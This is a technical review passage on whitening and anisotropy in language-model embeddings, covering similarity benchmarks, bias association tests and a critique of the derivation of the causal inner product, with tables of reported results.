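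After standardization, cosines in the late layers correlated with human ratings at least as well as those in the middle layers. Earlier studies had found little or no correlation in the last layers of these models, and some researchers concluded that late layers specialize in prediction and lose general word meaning. Late layers do retain this information, but a few coordinates had obscured it in the uncorrected cosines.

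In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) tested full whitening on word similarity and on STS-B, a sentence-similarity benchmark. They estimated the mean and covariance from up to 100,000 samples per model, using Wikipedia text for the transformers. Two of their seven models are SimCSE models, which are versions of BERT and RoBERTa with further contrastive training to push the vectors of different sentences apart.

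| Model | Average cosine before whitening | WordSim-353, before → after | SimLex-999, before → after | STS-B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.097 → 0.411 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.266 → 0.457 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.412 → 0.465 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.536 → 0.532 | 0.436 → 0.407 | 0.845 → 0.811 |
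| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.536 → 0.545 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.297 → 0.380 | 0.560 → 0.599 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.441 → 0.469 | 0.707 → 0.684 |

Raw cosines from GPT-2 hardly reflected word similarity, but whitening brought GPT-2 close to the level of the other models. The changes in word similarity for the SimCSE models were not statistically significant. Ono and colleagues did not test standardization, so it is unclear how much of GPT-2's gain required removing correlations between coordinates.

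### Sentence similarity

Most whitening experiments use sentences. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, averaged BERT's hidden states over all tokens and over the first and last layers to get one vector per sentence. They applied PCA whitening and, in some runs, kept only the k coordinates that had the highest variance before rescaling.

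On STS-B, the correlation for BERT-base (multiplied by 100) rose from 59.0 to 68.2 when Su and colleagues estimated the mean and covariance for whitening from a separate collection of sentences. It rose to 71.3 when they used the benchmark's own sentences, without the ratings. Keeping 256 of the 768 coordinates gave 71.4, so vectors a third as long worked just as well. BERT-flow, an earlier method that trains a neural network to map the sentence vectors onto an evenly spread cloud, had reached 70.7, so a linear map like whitening was enough for most of the gain.

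*WhiteningBERT* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test on four models and seven benchmarks, including SICK, a set of sentence pairs rated for relatedness.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks, before → after | SICK, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.97 → 67.76 | 63.75 → 60.28 |
| RoBERTa-base | 59.53 → 67.72 | 60.75 → 59.56 |
| DistilBERT | 64.12 → 68.30 | 63.84 → 58.31 |
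| LaBSE | 71.56 → 71.71 | 68.36 → 63.27 |

Whitening lowered the SICK score of every model, although Huang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. When Su and colleagues whitened BERT-base with SICK's own sentences, its score fell from 63.8 to 60.6, but keeping only the top 256 coordinates raised it to 62.2. The low-variance directions that full whitening magnifies therefore seem to cause some of the loss on this benchmark.

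The choice of layers affected these scores more than whitening did. Averaging BERT-base's first and last layers, instead of using the last layer alone, raised the seven-benchmark average by 7.0 points, and whitening then added another 4.8.

Whitening may not help models that already produce useful cosines. The gain was small for LaBSE, which learned to match sentences with their translations. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that whitening improved sentence-similarity scores for BERT and LLaMA but worsened them for ChatGPT embeddings, and concluded that it doesn't seem to work for fine-tuned models. Ono and colleagues' results for the two SimCSE models on STS-B agree with this conclusion.

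Other results show that this conclusion is too broad. Sentence-BERT is a version of BERT fine-tuned to produce sentence vectors. Su and colleagues raised its STS-B score from 77.6 to 80.5 by whitening its vectors with a transform fitted to the benchmark's sentences. *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) reports that whitening improved document retrieval for three embedding models on two datasets. But its search method builds a hierarchy of clusters, so the result doesn't test cosine similarity alone.

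The disagreement is probably due in part to the sentences used to estimate the covariance. Su and colleagues got their best STS-B results when they estimated it from the benchmark's own sentences, while Ono and colleagues used Wikipedia text and BERT's score fell. Their set-ups also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Still, whitening a model with one collection of text doesn't guarantee better cosine similarity scores on another.

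### Weighting words by frequency

For stored word vectors, the mean and covariance also depend on how much weight each word gets. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, point out that the usual calculation counts every word in the vocabulary once. In real English text, "the" makes up about 5.9% of all words, whereas "isotropy" occurs about three times in 100 million. Their method, Zipfian whitening, weights each word vector w by its frequency p(w):

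μ = Σ_w p(w) w

Σ = Σ_w p(w) (w − μ)(w − μ)ᵀ

Everything else is ordinary whitening. Yokoi and colleagues tested it on STS-B with sentence vectors built from static word vectors.

| Correction | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Centering, equal weights | 45.2 | 55.9 |
| Centering, frequency weights | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| All-but-the-top | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| Whitening, equal weights | 52.2 | 56.0 |
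| Whitening, frequency weights | 66.9 | 66.5 |

With equal weights, whitening slightly lowered the word2vec score. With frequency weights, it raised the score by 9.5 points.

Weighting by frequency sounds as if it should favor common words, but it does the opposite. A simplified case shows why. Suppose that every word has its own coordinate, so that a sentence vector a lists the share aᵢ of the sentence that each word i makes up. If words are independent draws with frequencies pᵢ, the dot product of two sentence vectors after frequency-weighted centering and whitening is

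Σᵢ (aᵢ − pᵢ)(bᵢ − pᵢ)/pᵢ = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ/pᵢ − 1

A word that appears in both sentences is weighted by 1/pᵢ, the inverse of its frequency, which is about 17 for "the" and about 29 million for "isotropy". Real word vectors have far fewer coordinates than there are words, so the effect is much weaker but in the same direction. Search engines have long used similar weights, because a shared rare word is a better clue to a text's topic than a shared "the".

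Hidden states don't need to be weighted by word frequency when the collection is ordinary text, because common words already appear in it more often. Yokoi and colleagues checked this by reweighting BERT's hidden states so that every word counted equally. Whitening with these equal weights lowered the STS-B score from 63.8 to 60.5, whereas ordinary whitening raised it to 64.9. RoBERTa's score rose from 60.8 to 61.3 with equal weights and to 65.6 with ordinary whitening. The choice of weights does matter for the causal inner product, which gives every token equal weight. These benchmarks can't determine the right weights for it, since they measure the similarity of sentences and not the angles between concepts.

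Yokoi and colleagues also used frequency weights to measure how even the covariance spectrum is. Across original and corrected versions of three sets of word vectors, this measure correlated at 0.90 with STS-B scores, compared with about 0 for IsoScore and −0.07 for the average cosine. However, vectors corrected by Zipfian whitening get the highest possible value on the weighted measure by construction, and they also have the best STS-B scores. If the comparison included these vectors, their guaranteed high value accounts for part of the 0.90 correlation.

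The link between whitening and rare words also makes sentence benchmarks weaker evidence about meaning. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) applied several ways of combining and correcting token vectors to BERT and to a null model that gives each token a random vector. After correction, the random vectors scored close to BERT on sentence similarity. Random vectors contain no information about meaning, so their similarity can only reflect which tokens two sentences share. A higher score after whitening may therefore come partly from better weighting of shared words.

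Word-similarity tests avoid this problem. Random vectors for "car" and "automobile" would be no more alike than those for "car" and "noon", so they could not match human ratings. The gains on these tests for GPT-2, RoBERTa and BERT are therefore better evidence that correction reveals meaning already in the hidden states.

### Training for evenness, and partial whitening

If uneven vectors were bad for models in general, making them more even during training should improve performance. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, tested three methods of doing this:

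- Cosine regularization is the penalty on average cosines that Gao and colleagues proposed.
- Spectrum control pushes the singular values of the output matrix towards a flatter pattern.
- A flow model maps the hidden states onto an evenly spread cloud, as in BERT-flow.

None of the methods consistently improved results in language understanding, translation or summarization. Spectrum control changed the geometry most and did the most harm. It made the output embeddings of the translation model M-BART almost perfectly isotropic, but the BLEU score fell from 26.2 to 22.9 for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German to English. On some language-understanding tasks, models trained with it gave the same answer to every question. This failure suggests that the penalty disrupted training, so it is weak evidence about the effect of isotropy itself.

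Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, added a version of IsoScore to the fine-tuning loss, with a weight that could reward either more or less isotropic hidden states. A small batch of text gives a poor estimate of the covariance matrix, so they combined each batch's estimate with one from a much larger sample. Across three models and nine tasks, making hidden states less isotropic tended to improve performance, and making them more isotropic lowered it in nearly all cases.

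These results don't contradict the gains in similarity scores, because a trained layer can adapt to uneven inputs. As in Cain's experiment, the next layer's weights can undo any invertible change to the hidden states. Whitening therefore gives a trained layer no new information, though it may make training easier or harder. Cosine similarity has no weights to adjust, so differences in variance directly affect it. A model can therefore work best with uneven hidden states even if their raw cosines are a poor guide to meaning.

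Rudman and Eickhoff also argue that benchmark gains from centering are unrelated to isotropy, which they define as equal variance in all directions. They are right under that definition, but a large mean vector still distorts cosine similarities between uncentered embeddings.

A more specific argument against full whitening is that the differences in variance may themselves be informative. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *ACE*, make this case for recommender systems, which predict what a user will choose next. They start from language-model embeddings of product descriptions and argue that the order of the eigenvalues reflects semantic importance, which whitening erases. Their method replaces each singular value σ of the embedding matrix with

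g(σ) = √(σ² / (σ² + λ))

When λ is 0, every direction gets the same weight, as in full whitening. When λ is very large, g(σ) is close to σ/√λ, which keeps the original proportions. Singular values of 10 and 1, for example, have a ratio of 10 in the original data, about 3.2 when λ is 10, and 1 under full whitening. The formula is the same as for whitening with a constant added to the eigenvalues, except that Lee and colleagues don't center the embeddings. The constant that other researchers add for numerical stability therefore also controls how strong the correction is.

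Lee and colleagues compared ACE with WhitenRec+, which whitens embeddings in groups, and with LLM2X, which reduces their dimensionality by principal component analysis without whitening. Recall@20 is the share of cases in which the user's next choice was among the top 20 recommendations.

| Dataset | LLM2X | WhitenRec+ | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.129 |
| Toys | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
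| Yelp | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.089 |
| Movies | 0.266 | 0.277 | 0.283 |

The results favor adjustable whitening but don't isolate the effect of full whitening, because WhitenRec+ also has an extra trained network that ACE lacks, and Lee and colleagues tuned λ for ACE. The experiment also doesn't test similarity scores directly, since the embeddings are only the starting point for a model that learns from users' choices.

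*Isotropy Matters* tested whitening on code search, where models match comments to code, and varied the constant added to the eigenvalues beforehand. Models without task-specific fine-tuning did best with constants of 0.1 or 0.01, which left their IsoScores between 0.2 and 0.8. A fine-tuned version of CodeBERT did best with 0.0001, which made its vectors almost perfectly isotropic. The best constant depends partly on the scale of each model's vectors, so no single value will suit all models. These results support partial whitening as a default, but they also show that a fine-tuned model can benefit from a strong correction.

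### Bias tests before and after whitening

Correction can also reverse the conclusions of a study. Ono and colleagues examined the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which social scientists use to measure stereotypes in word vectors. The test compares two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. In the health test, X contains words for mental illnesses, Y words for physical illnesses, A words for "temporary" and B words for "permanent". Each target word w gets a score for how much closer it is to A than to B:

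s(w) = mean_{a∈A} cos(w, a) − mean_{b∈B} cos(w, b)

The effect size is the difference between the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

d = (mean_{x∈X} s(x) − mean_{y∈Y} s(y)) / std_{w∈X∪Y} s(w)

By convention, an effect size of 0.8 is large. To test significance, Ono and colleagues repeatedly split the target words at random into two equal sets and counted how often the resulting difference was larger than the observed one.

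In ten standard tests on seven models, 48 of the 70 results kept their significance status after whitening, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. GPT-2's effect in the health test went from −0.01 to 1.55. A researcher using raw cosines would conclude that GPT-2 doesn't associate mental illness with "temporary" any more than it does physical illness, but would report a very strong association after whitening.

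The average cosine poorly predicts which models' test results change after correction. The last column of the table gives the number of tests in which the effect size changed by more than 0.5, calculated from the values Ono and colleagues report.

| Model | Average cosine | Changes in significance (of 10) | Effects that moved by more than 0.5 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 5 | 8 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1 | 4 |
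| BERT | 0.821 | 5 | 5 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 3 | 4 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 4 | 1 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 | 3 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 | 5 |

RoBERTa has the second-highest average cosine but only one change in significance, which the definition of d helps explain. Adding the same constant to every cosine leaves s(w) unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Multiplying every cosine by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator of d equally, so d stays the same. Unevenness affects the test only if it distorts some word sets more than others, and the average cosine doesn't measure that.

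Counting changes in significance also doesn't show how much the effects changed. Three of RoBERTa's effects moved by more than 0.5 without crossing the significance threshold, including one that went from −0.28 to 0.50. SimCSE-BERT's health effect rose only from 0.96 to 1.38 but became significant, because its original p-value of 0.052 was already close to the 0.05 threshold.

A changed score doesn't by itself show which score is right. Ono and colleagues favor the whitened scores, and for GPT-2 they have two good reasons. Whitening more than doubled the correlation between the model's cosine similarities and human ratings on WordSim-353. It also restored associations that almost any text would support. Before whitening, GPT-2 placed weapons closer to pleasant words than it placed musical instruments, with an effect of −0.87. After whitening, musical instruments were closer, with an effect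 of 1.05.

The tests on race make this second argument less convincing. Psychologists have found that people associate European-American names with pleasant words more readily than African-American names, just as they associate flowers with pleasant words more readily than insects. Whitening removed the racial association in all three of BERT's race tests and in two of GPT-2's three. Ono and colleagues treat the raw cosines' failure to associate instruments with pleasant words as an error, but they treat the racial associations that whitening removed as overestimates. If agreement with human associations is the standard, whitening improves the results on flowers and instruments but worsens many of the results on race.

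Technical choices could also affect the results. For the transformers, Ono and colleagues estimated the covariance from samples of sentences but applied the correction to vectors for single words, averaged over up to 20 contexts, so the whitened word vectors may not have equal variance in every direction. They added 0.001 to the eigenvalues and did not test other constants or other collections of text. The health test has only six words in each target set, so a few words can strongly affect its result. GPT-2's effect of 1.55 would be more convincing if it held across different constants, collections of text and word lists.

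Even if a score were stable, it would still be unclear what it measures. Ono and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree on whether association tests predict bias in a model's behavior, and they did not compare either of GPT-2's health scores with the text it generates about mental and physical illness. They recommend reporting raw and whitened results side by side.

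## The derivation of the inverse-covariance inner product

Human ratings can show whether whitening improves cosines between words or sentences, but they don't establish what the angle should be between two concepts, such as the change from male to female and the change from English to French. Park and colleagues instead start from the principle that concepts should be at right angles if they can vary independently. Their derivation combines a fact about the softmax that is true of every model with assumptions about concepts and vocabularies that may not hold.

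### Predictions do not determine angles

Let A be any invertible d × d matrix and β any vector with d coordinates. Replace every unembedding vector and every final hidden state with

γ′(y) = Aγ(y) + β and λ′(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x)

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹. The new logits are

λ′(x)ᵀγ′(y) = λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹(Aγ(y) + β) = λ(x)ᵀγ(y) + λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹β

The last term is the same for every token y, so it cancels in the softmax and all the probabilities stay the same.

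The angles between unembedding vectors do change. Suppose two differences between unembedding vectors are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. Choosing A = diag(1/10, 1) turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Choosing A = diag(1/100, 1) turns them into (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), with a cosine of −0.98. All three versions of the model make the same predictions. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves the same result starting from the hidden states. Any invertible map of them, including whitening, leaves the token predictions unchanged if the unembedding matrix compensates for it.

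The training loss depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it is the same for every version of the vectors that gives the same probabilities. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary dot products between unembedding vectors to be meaningful.

But the optimizer also influences training, and its steps do depend on the coordinates. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) study a simplified model in which every token is a combination of binary concepts. They prove that gradient descent on part of the loss makes a concept's direction among the hidden states parallel to its direction among the unembedding vectors, if the directions start orthogonal and equal in length. They argue that gradient descent can also leave independent concepts almost orthogonal under the ordinary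 dot product. The proof doesn't directly cover Adam, but it shows how raw cosines could be meaningful even though the loss doesn't guarantee it.

### Concepts that can vary freely

Park and colleagues define a concept as a factor of the output that can change while everything else stays the same. They consider binary concepts with an order, such as male⇒female. Each concept has counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists:

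| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king | queen |
| French | roi | reine |

English⇒French and male⇒female are therefore separable. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because no word can be changed into French and into Russian at once.

A concept W has a direction γ_W among the unembedding vectors if the differences for all its counterfactual pairs are positive multiples of γ_W. For male⇒female, γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") would then be parallel. The softmax formula connects this direction to the model's predictions:

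log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x)ᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α λ(x)ᵀγ_W

The number α is positive and can differ from pair to pair.

The same concept can also have a direction λ_W among the hidden states. Adding λ_W to a hidden state should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds for any separable concept Z, such as "roi" over "king". By the formula above, this requires

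λ_Wᵀγ_W > 0 and λ_Wᵀγ_Z = 0

In real models, the differences for a concept are only roughly parallel, so Park and colleagues average them. They use 27 concepts with 4 to 63 pairs each. Every word must be a single token, which excludes "princess" in LLaMA-2. A token can also have several uses. For example, "est" is French for "east" but also the start of "estuary". Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that "king" and "queen" also differ in their first letter and in their rank in a deck of cards. They add that a concept like truthfulness has no single-token pairs. The derivation therefore applies to a limited set of concepts, and even for those the estimated directions are noisy.

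### From right angles to the inverse covariance

Any inner product on the unembedding differences has the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix. It is a causal inner product if γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0 for every pair of separable concepts. The definition doesn't restrict other pairs, so an inner product that made nearly all concepts orthogonal would also qualify. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening makes nearly all concepts orthogonal.

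If M defines a causal inner product, the vector Mγ_W meets both conditions for λ_W, because its dot product with γ_W is γ_WᵀMγ_W > 0 and its dot product with γ_Z is γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0. If W is separable from enough other concepts for their directions to span the remaining d − 1 dimensions, only one direction meets these conditions. Then λ_W = Mγ_W, up to a positive factor, so M converts a concept's direction among the unembedding vectors into its direction among the hidden states.

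Finding M by collecting thousands of concepts is impractical, so Park and colleagues add an assumption about the vocabulary. They assume that if a token is drawn uniformly at random, its scores λ_Wᵀγ and λ_Zᵀγ for two separable concepts are uncorrelated. For example, learning that a random word is French shouldn't indicate whether it refers to a man or a woman.

Now suppose that there are d concepts, each separable from all the others, whose directions γ₁, …, γ_d form a basis of the space. Scale each direction so that γᵢᵀMγᵢ = 1, and let G be the matrix with these directions as its columns. Because the directions are orthogonal under M and have length 1,

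GᵀMG = I

Solving for M gives M = G⁻ᵀG⁻¹, and therefore

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ

The hidden-state direction of concept i is Mγᵢ. For two different concepts i and j, the assumption of uncorrelated scores says that

γᵢᵀM Cov(γ) Mγⱼ = 0

All the off-diagonal entries of GᵀM Cov(γ) MG are therefore zero. Call this diagonal matrix D⁻¹. Since GᵀMG = I implies MG = G⁻ᵀ, it simplifies to G⁻¹Cov(γ)G⁻ᵀ = D⁻¹, and inverting both sides gives

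GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D

If D is the identity matrix, this equation becomes Cov(γ) = GGᵀ. But GGᵀ is also M⁻¹, so M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, and the causal inner product of u and v is uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v.

### The free matrix D

The derivation does not require D = I. The matrix M has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and requiring d concepts to be mutually orthogonal imposes only d(d − 1)/2 conditions. That leaves d degrees of freedom, or 4,096 for LLaMA-2 7B. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing D and that they set D = I to get a simple formula.

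To see what D means, write each token's centered vector as a mixture of the concept directions:

γ(y) − μ = a₁γ₁ + … + a_dγ_d

The covariance matrix of the amounts a₁, …, a_d is G⁻¹Cov(γ)G⁻ᵀ = D⁻¹. The amount of concept i, measured in units of γᵢ, therefore has variance 1/Dᵢ across the vocabulary. Setting D = I makes one standard deviation the unit of length for every concept. As with whitening in general, a concept that barely varies across the vocabulary then counts as much as one that varies a lot.

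Choosing D = I is practical because researchers can then compute M from Cov(γ) alone, without knowing any concept directions. Unless D is a multiple of I, they would have to find the directions first.

The d basis concepts are orthogonal under every D, but the angles between other directions depend on D. Suppose that Cov(γ) = diag(100, 1) and that the two concept directions lie along the axes. With D = I, M is diag(1/100, 1), and the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0. With D = diag(1/100, 1), M is the identity matrix, and their cosine is 0.98. Both matrices define causal inner products, and the second is the ordinary dot product. The ordinary dot product is causal whenever the concept directions are eigenvectors of Cov(γ). In that case, orthogonality between separable concepts can't show that whitening is better, because their raw cosines are also 0.

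Assuming that a full basis exists is also a strong assumption. For LLaMA-2, it requires 4,096 concepts, each separable from every other. They can only be separable in pairs, not all jointly, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can contain every combination of at most 14 binary concepts (2¹⁴ = 16,384). Park and colleagues' 27 concepts cover less than 1% of the dimensions, and some are not separable from each other.

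### The assumption of uncorrelated scores

A vocabulary of four tokens shows how the covariance matrix makes concept directions orthogonal and when it fails to. The first coordinate represents male⇒female and the second English⇒French, so the concept directions are the two axes. The tokens are "king" at (−1, −1), "queen" at (1, −1), "roi" at (−1, 1) and "reine" at (1, 1). The table shows the cosine between the two concept directions under Cov(γ)⁻¹ for three ways of computing the covariance.

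| Tokens and weights | Correlation of the coordinates | Cosine between the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All four, equally weighted | 0 | 0 |
| Weights of 30%, 30%, 30% and 10% for "reine" | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Reine" missing, the others equally weighted | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The second row represents text in which French words refer to men more often than to women. The concepts are still separable, but their scores are correlated, so they are no longer orthogonal under the inner product. Park and colleagues therefore sample words from the vocabulary rather than from text.

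The third row shows that equal weights don't fully solve the problem. A tokenizer gives single tokens mainly to frequent strings, so it may include "king", "queen" and "roi" but split "reine" into pieces. Imbalances in text can therefore reappear in the vocabulary. With tens of thousands of tokens, one missing word makes little difference, but a systematic gap, such as fewer feminine forms in French than in English, could change the angle.

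Park and colleagues check the assumption by plotting the scores of all 32,000 LLaMA-2 tokens on pairs of concepts. The scores for male⇒female and English⇒French are uncorrelated, while those for two inseparable concepts, the changes from "accept" to "accepts" and from "add" to "adding", are correlated. However, they compute the hidden-state directions as λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, so the covariance of the scores is

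λ_WᵀCov(γ)λ_Z = γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹Cov(γ)Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z = γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z

This is the causal inner product, and the correlation of the scores is exactly the whitened cosine. The plots therefore repeat the finding that the two concept directions are nearly orthogonal and don't test the assumption separately. An independent test would estimate λ_W from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Park and colleagues avoid this because contexts that differ in only one concept are hard to find.

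### The whitened cosine without the causal reading

The cosine under this inner product is the ordinary cosine between the whitened differences Cov(γ)^(−1/2)u and Cov(γ)^(−1/2)v. Researchers can therefore whiten the concept differences once and use ordinary angles and distances. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), for instance, compares concept directions from several languages this way.

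This cosine is useful even if the assumptions about concepts are wrong. Like any whitened cosine, it stays the same under every invertible linear map, and the shift β cancels in differences between unembedding vectors. With Cov(γ) = diag(100, 1), the three versions of the model that gave raw cosines of 0.98, 0 and −0.98 all have a whitened cosine of 0. This argument requires only a fixed vocabulary and an invertible covariance matrix, not separable concepts, uncorrelated scores or D.

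The inner product uᵀCov(λ)v, where Cov(λ) is the covariance of the final hidden states over a collection of texts, is also invariant, so invariance alone doesn't determine the choice of Cov(γ)⁻¹. The change of coordinates turns u into Au and Cov(λ) into A⁻ᵀCov(λ)A⁻¹, and the factors of A cancel. But this inner product measures something different from uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v. If u is γ("queen") − γ("king") and v is γ("roi") − γ("king"), then uᵀCov(λ)v is the covariance, across contexts, of the log odds of "queen" over "king" and of "roi" over "king". It would be negative if French contexts were mostly followed by words about men. Park and colleagues want to exclude such associations.

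### Opposite changes to the two kinds of vectors

Whitening the unembedding vectors means choosing A = Cov(γ)^(−1/2), so the matching factor for the hidden states is A⁻ᵀ = Cov(γ)^(1/2). This shrinks the unembedding vectors along the directions in which they vary most and stretches the hidden states along those same directions.

If Cov(γ) = diag(100, 1), γ = (10, 1) and λ = (0.1, 1), the logit is 0.1 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 2. Whitening divides the first coordinate of γ by 10 and multiplies the first coordinate of λ by 10, so both vectors become (1, 1) and the logit is still 2. Dividing both first coordinates by 10 would give (1, 1) and (0.01, 1), and the logit would drop to 1.01.

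The two vectors coincide in this example because λ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ, which is the relation between a concept's two directions when D = I. In general,

Cov(γ)^(1/2)λ_W = Cov(γ)^(1/2)Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W = Cov(γ)^(−1/2)γ_W

After the transformation, a concept thus has the same direction in both spaces, which Park and colleagues call unification.

Nguyen and Leng rewrite the length of a transformed hidden-state difference δ in a form that shows why the amplification makes sense:

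‖Cov(γ)^(1/2)δ‖ = ‖Cδ‖ / √n

C is the matrix whose rows are the n unembedding vectors minus their mean. Each entry of Cδ is how much δ changes one token's logit, minus the average change over all tokens. The transformed length is therefore the standard deviation of the logit changes across the vocabulary. With Cov(γ) = diag(100, 1), a step of (1, 0) has transformed length 10 and a step of (0, 1) has transformed length 1, because the first spreads the logits ten times as much.

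Equal changes in logits can have very unequal effects on probabilities. If a context leaves only "father" and "uncle" as plausible continuations, a small change to the logit of "toaster" makes no practical difference. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the single matrix Cov(γ) with Cov[γ | λ], which weights each token by its probability in the context. For a small step δ, the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the step is approximately ½δᵀCov[γ | λ]δ. At λ = 0, all tokens are equally probable and Cov[γ | λ] equals Cov(γ), so the original causal inner product measures sensitivity at a point very different from most real contexts.

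Whitening hidden states with their own covariance is a different operation. The table compares the two inner products for hidden-state differences a and b and for unembedding differences u and v.

| Vectors compared | Causal inner product | Whitening with the vectors' own covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding differences | uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v | uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v |
| Hidden-state differences | aᵀCov(γ)b | aᵀCov(λ)⁻¹b |

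If the hidden states also have a covariance of diag(100, 1), whitening with that covariance turns λ = (0.1, 1) into (0.01, 1), whereas the causal transformation turns it into (1, 1). The two methods give the same cosines only if Cov(λ) is proportional to Cov(γ)⁻¹, which would mean that hidden states vary least in the directions where unembedding vectors vary most.

The kind of whitening therefore matters when comparing published results. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* and Huang and colleagues both whiten with the vectors' own covariance. The former reports whitened cosines that fall from 0.47 in layer 0 to −0.23 in layer 30, and the latter report sentence-similarity scores. Neither result is evidence for or against the causal inner product, whose derivation covers only the last layer, where the model takes dot products of hidden states with unembedding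 vectors.

If λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, a concept's hidden-state direction is its unembedding direction with the component along each eigenvector of Cov(γ) divided by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. Hidden-state directions should therefore lean towards low-variance eigenvectors. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) found this pattern in *Concepts Whisper*. In the 11 models where they could build concept directions from single-token unembedding vectors, these directions leaned on average towards high-variance eigenvectors. Directions built from last-layer hidden states leaned towards low-variance eigenvectors in all 17 models tested, and did so more than random directions in 13 of them.

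The size of the effect varies widely between models. In Qwen3-8B, half of the squared length of a typical concept direction lies along eigenvectors that together account for less than 0.1% of the unembedding variance. By the same measure, concept directions in Llama-3.2-3B are no more concentrated along low-variance eigenvectors than random directions are. Rogue dimensions could also produce the pattern without any special relation between concepts, since a coordinate on which hidden states differ greatly can have little variance among the unembedding vectors. The result agrees with the derivation on the direction of the shift but doesn't confirm the exact formula.

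### Choices in estimating the covariance

Before computing Cov(γ), researchers have to choose the tokens, their weights, and whether to center the vectors or add a constant to the eigenvalues.

Park and colleagues subtract the mean unembedding vector when computing the covariance, whereas Acharya and colleagues use the uncentered matrix E[γγᵀ]. Adding the same vector β to every unembedding vector changes the uncentered matrix but not the model's predictions. For example, suppose that Cov(γ) = diag(100, 1) and the mean is zero. The whitened cosine of (10, 1) and (10, −1) is then 0 with either matrix. Adding (0, 10) to every unembedding vector leaves Cov(γ) unchanged but turns the uncentered matrix into diag(100, 101), which raises the cosine of the same two vectors to 0.98. The causal inner product should therefore use the centered matrix.

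Centering the individual vectors is a separate choice. It doesn't affect a concept defined by a contrast, because the mean cancels in γ("queen") − γ("king"). *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2025) extends the theory to features without a natural opposite, such as whether a word is about an animal. The vector for such a feature does depend on the origin, which is usually the vocabulary mean for whitened unembedding vectors.

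**Tokens and weights.** Assuming uncorrelated scores gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, including fragments, symbols and strings that hardly ever occur. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) discarded about 70,000 of Gemma 2-2B's 256,128 tokens as rare or meaningless before whitening. Its sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors into separate features, learned meaningful features only with whitening. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) kept the full vocabulary of Gemma 2B and reached similar conclusions with and without whitening. The two projects used the vectors for different purposes, so their results don't show which set of tokens is better.

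Acharya and colleagues tested eight versions of the matrix. Their score is negative when hidden-state concept directions lean towards low-variance eigenvectors, and they averaged it over 17 models.

| Matrix | Uncentered | Centered |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of selected languages, equal weights | −0.275 | −0.288 |
| Tokens of selected languages, frequency weights | −0.350 | −0.367 |
| Full vocabulary, equal weights | −0.274 | −0.271 |
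| Input embeddings | −0.271 | −0.269 |

Frequency weights changed the score far more than centering or the set of tokens did. However, the score describes where concept directions lie relative to the eigenvectors, not the angles between those directions. Even a small change in the matrix could alter the cosine between two directions that lie mostly along eigenvectors with tiny eigenvalues.

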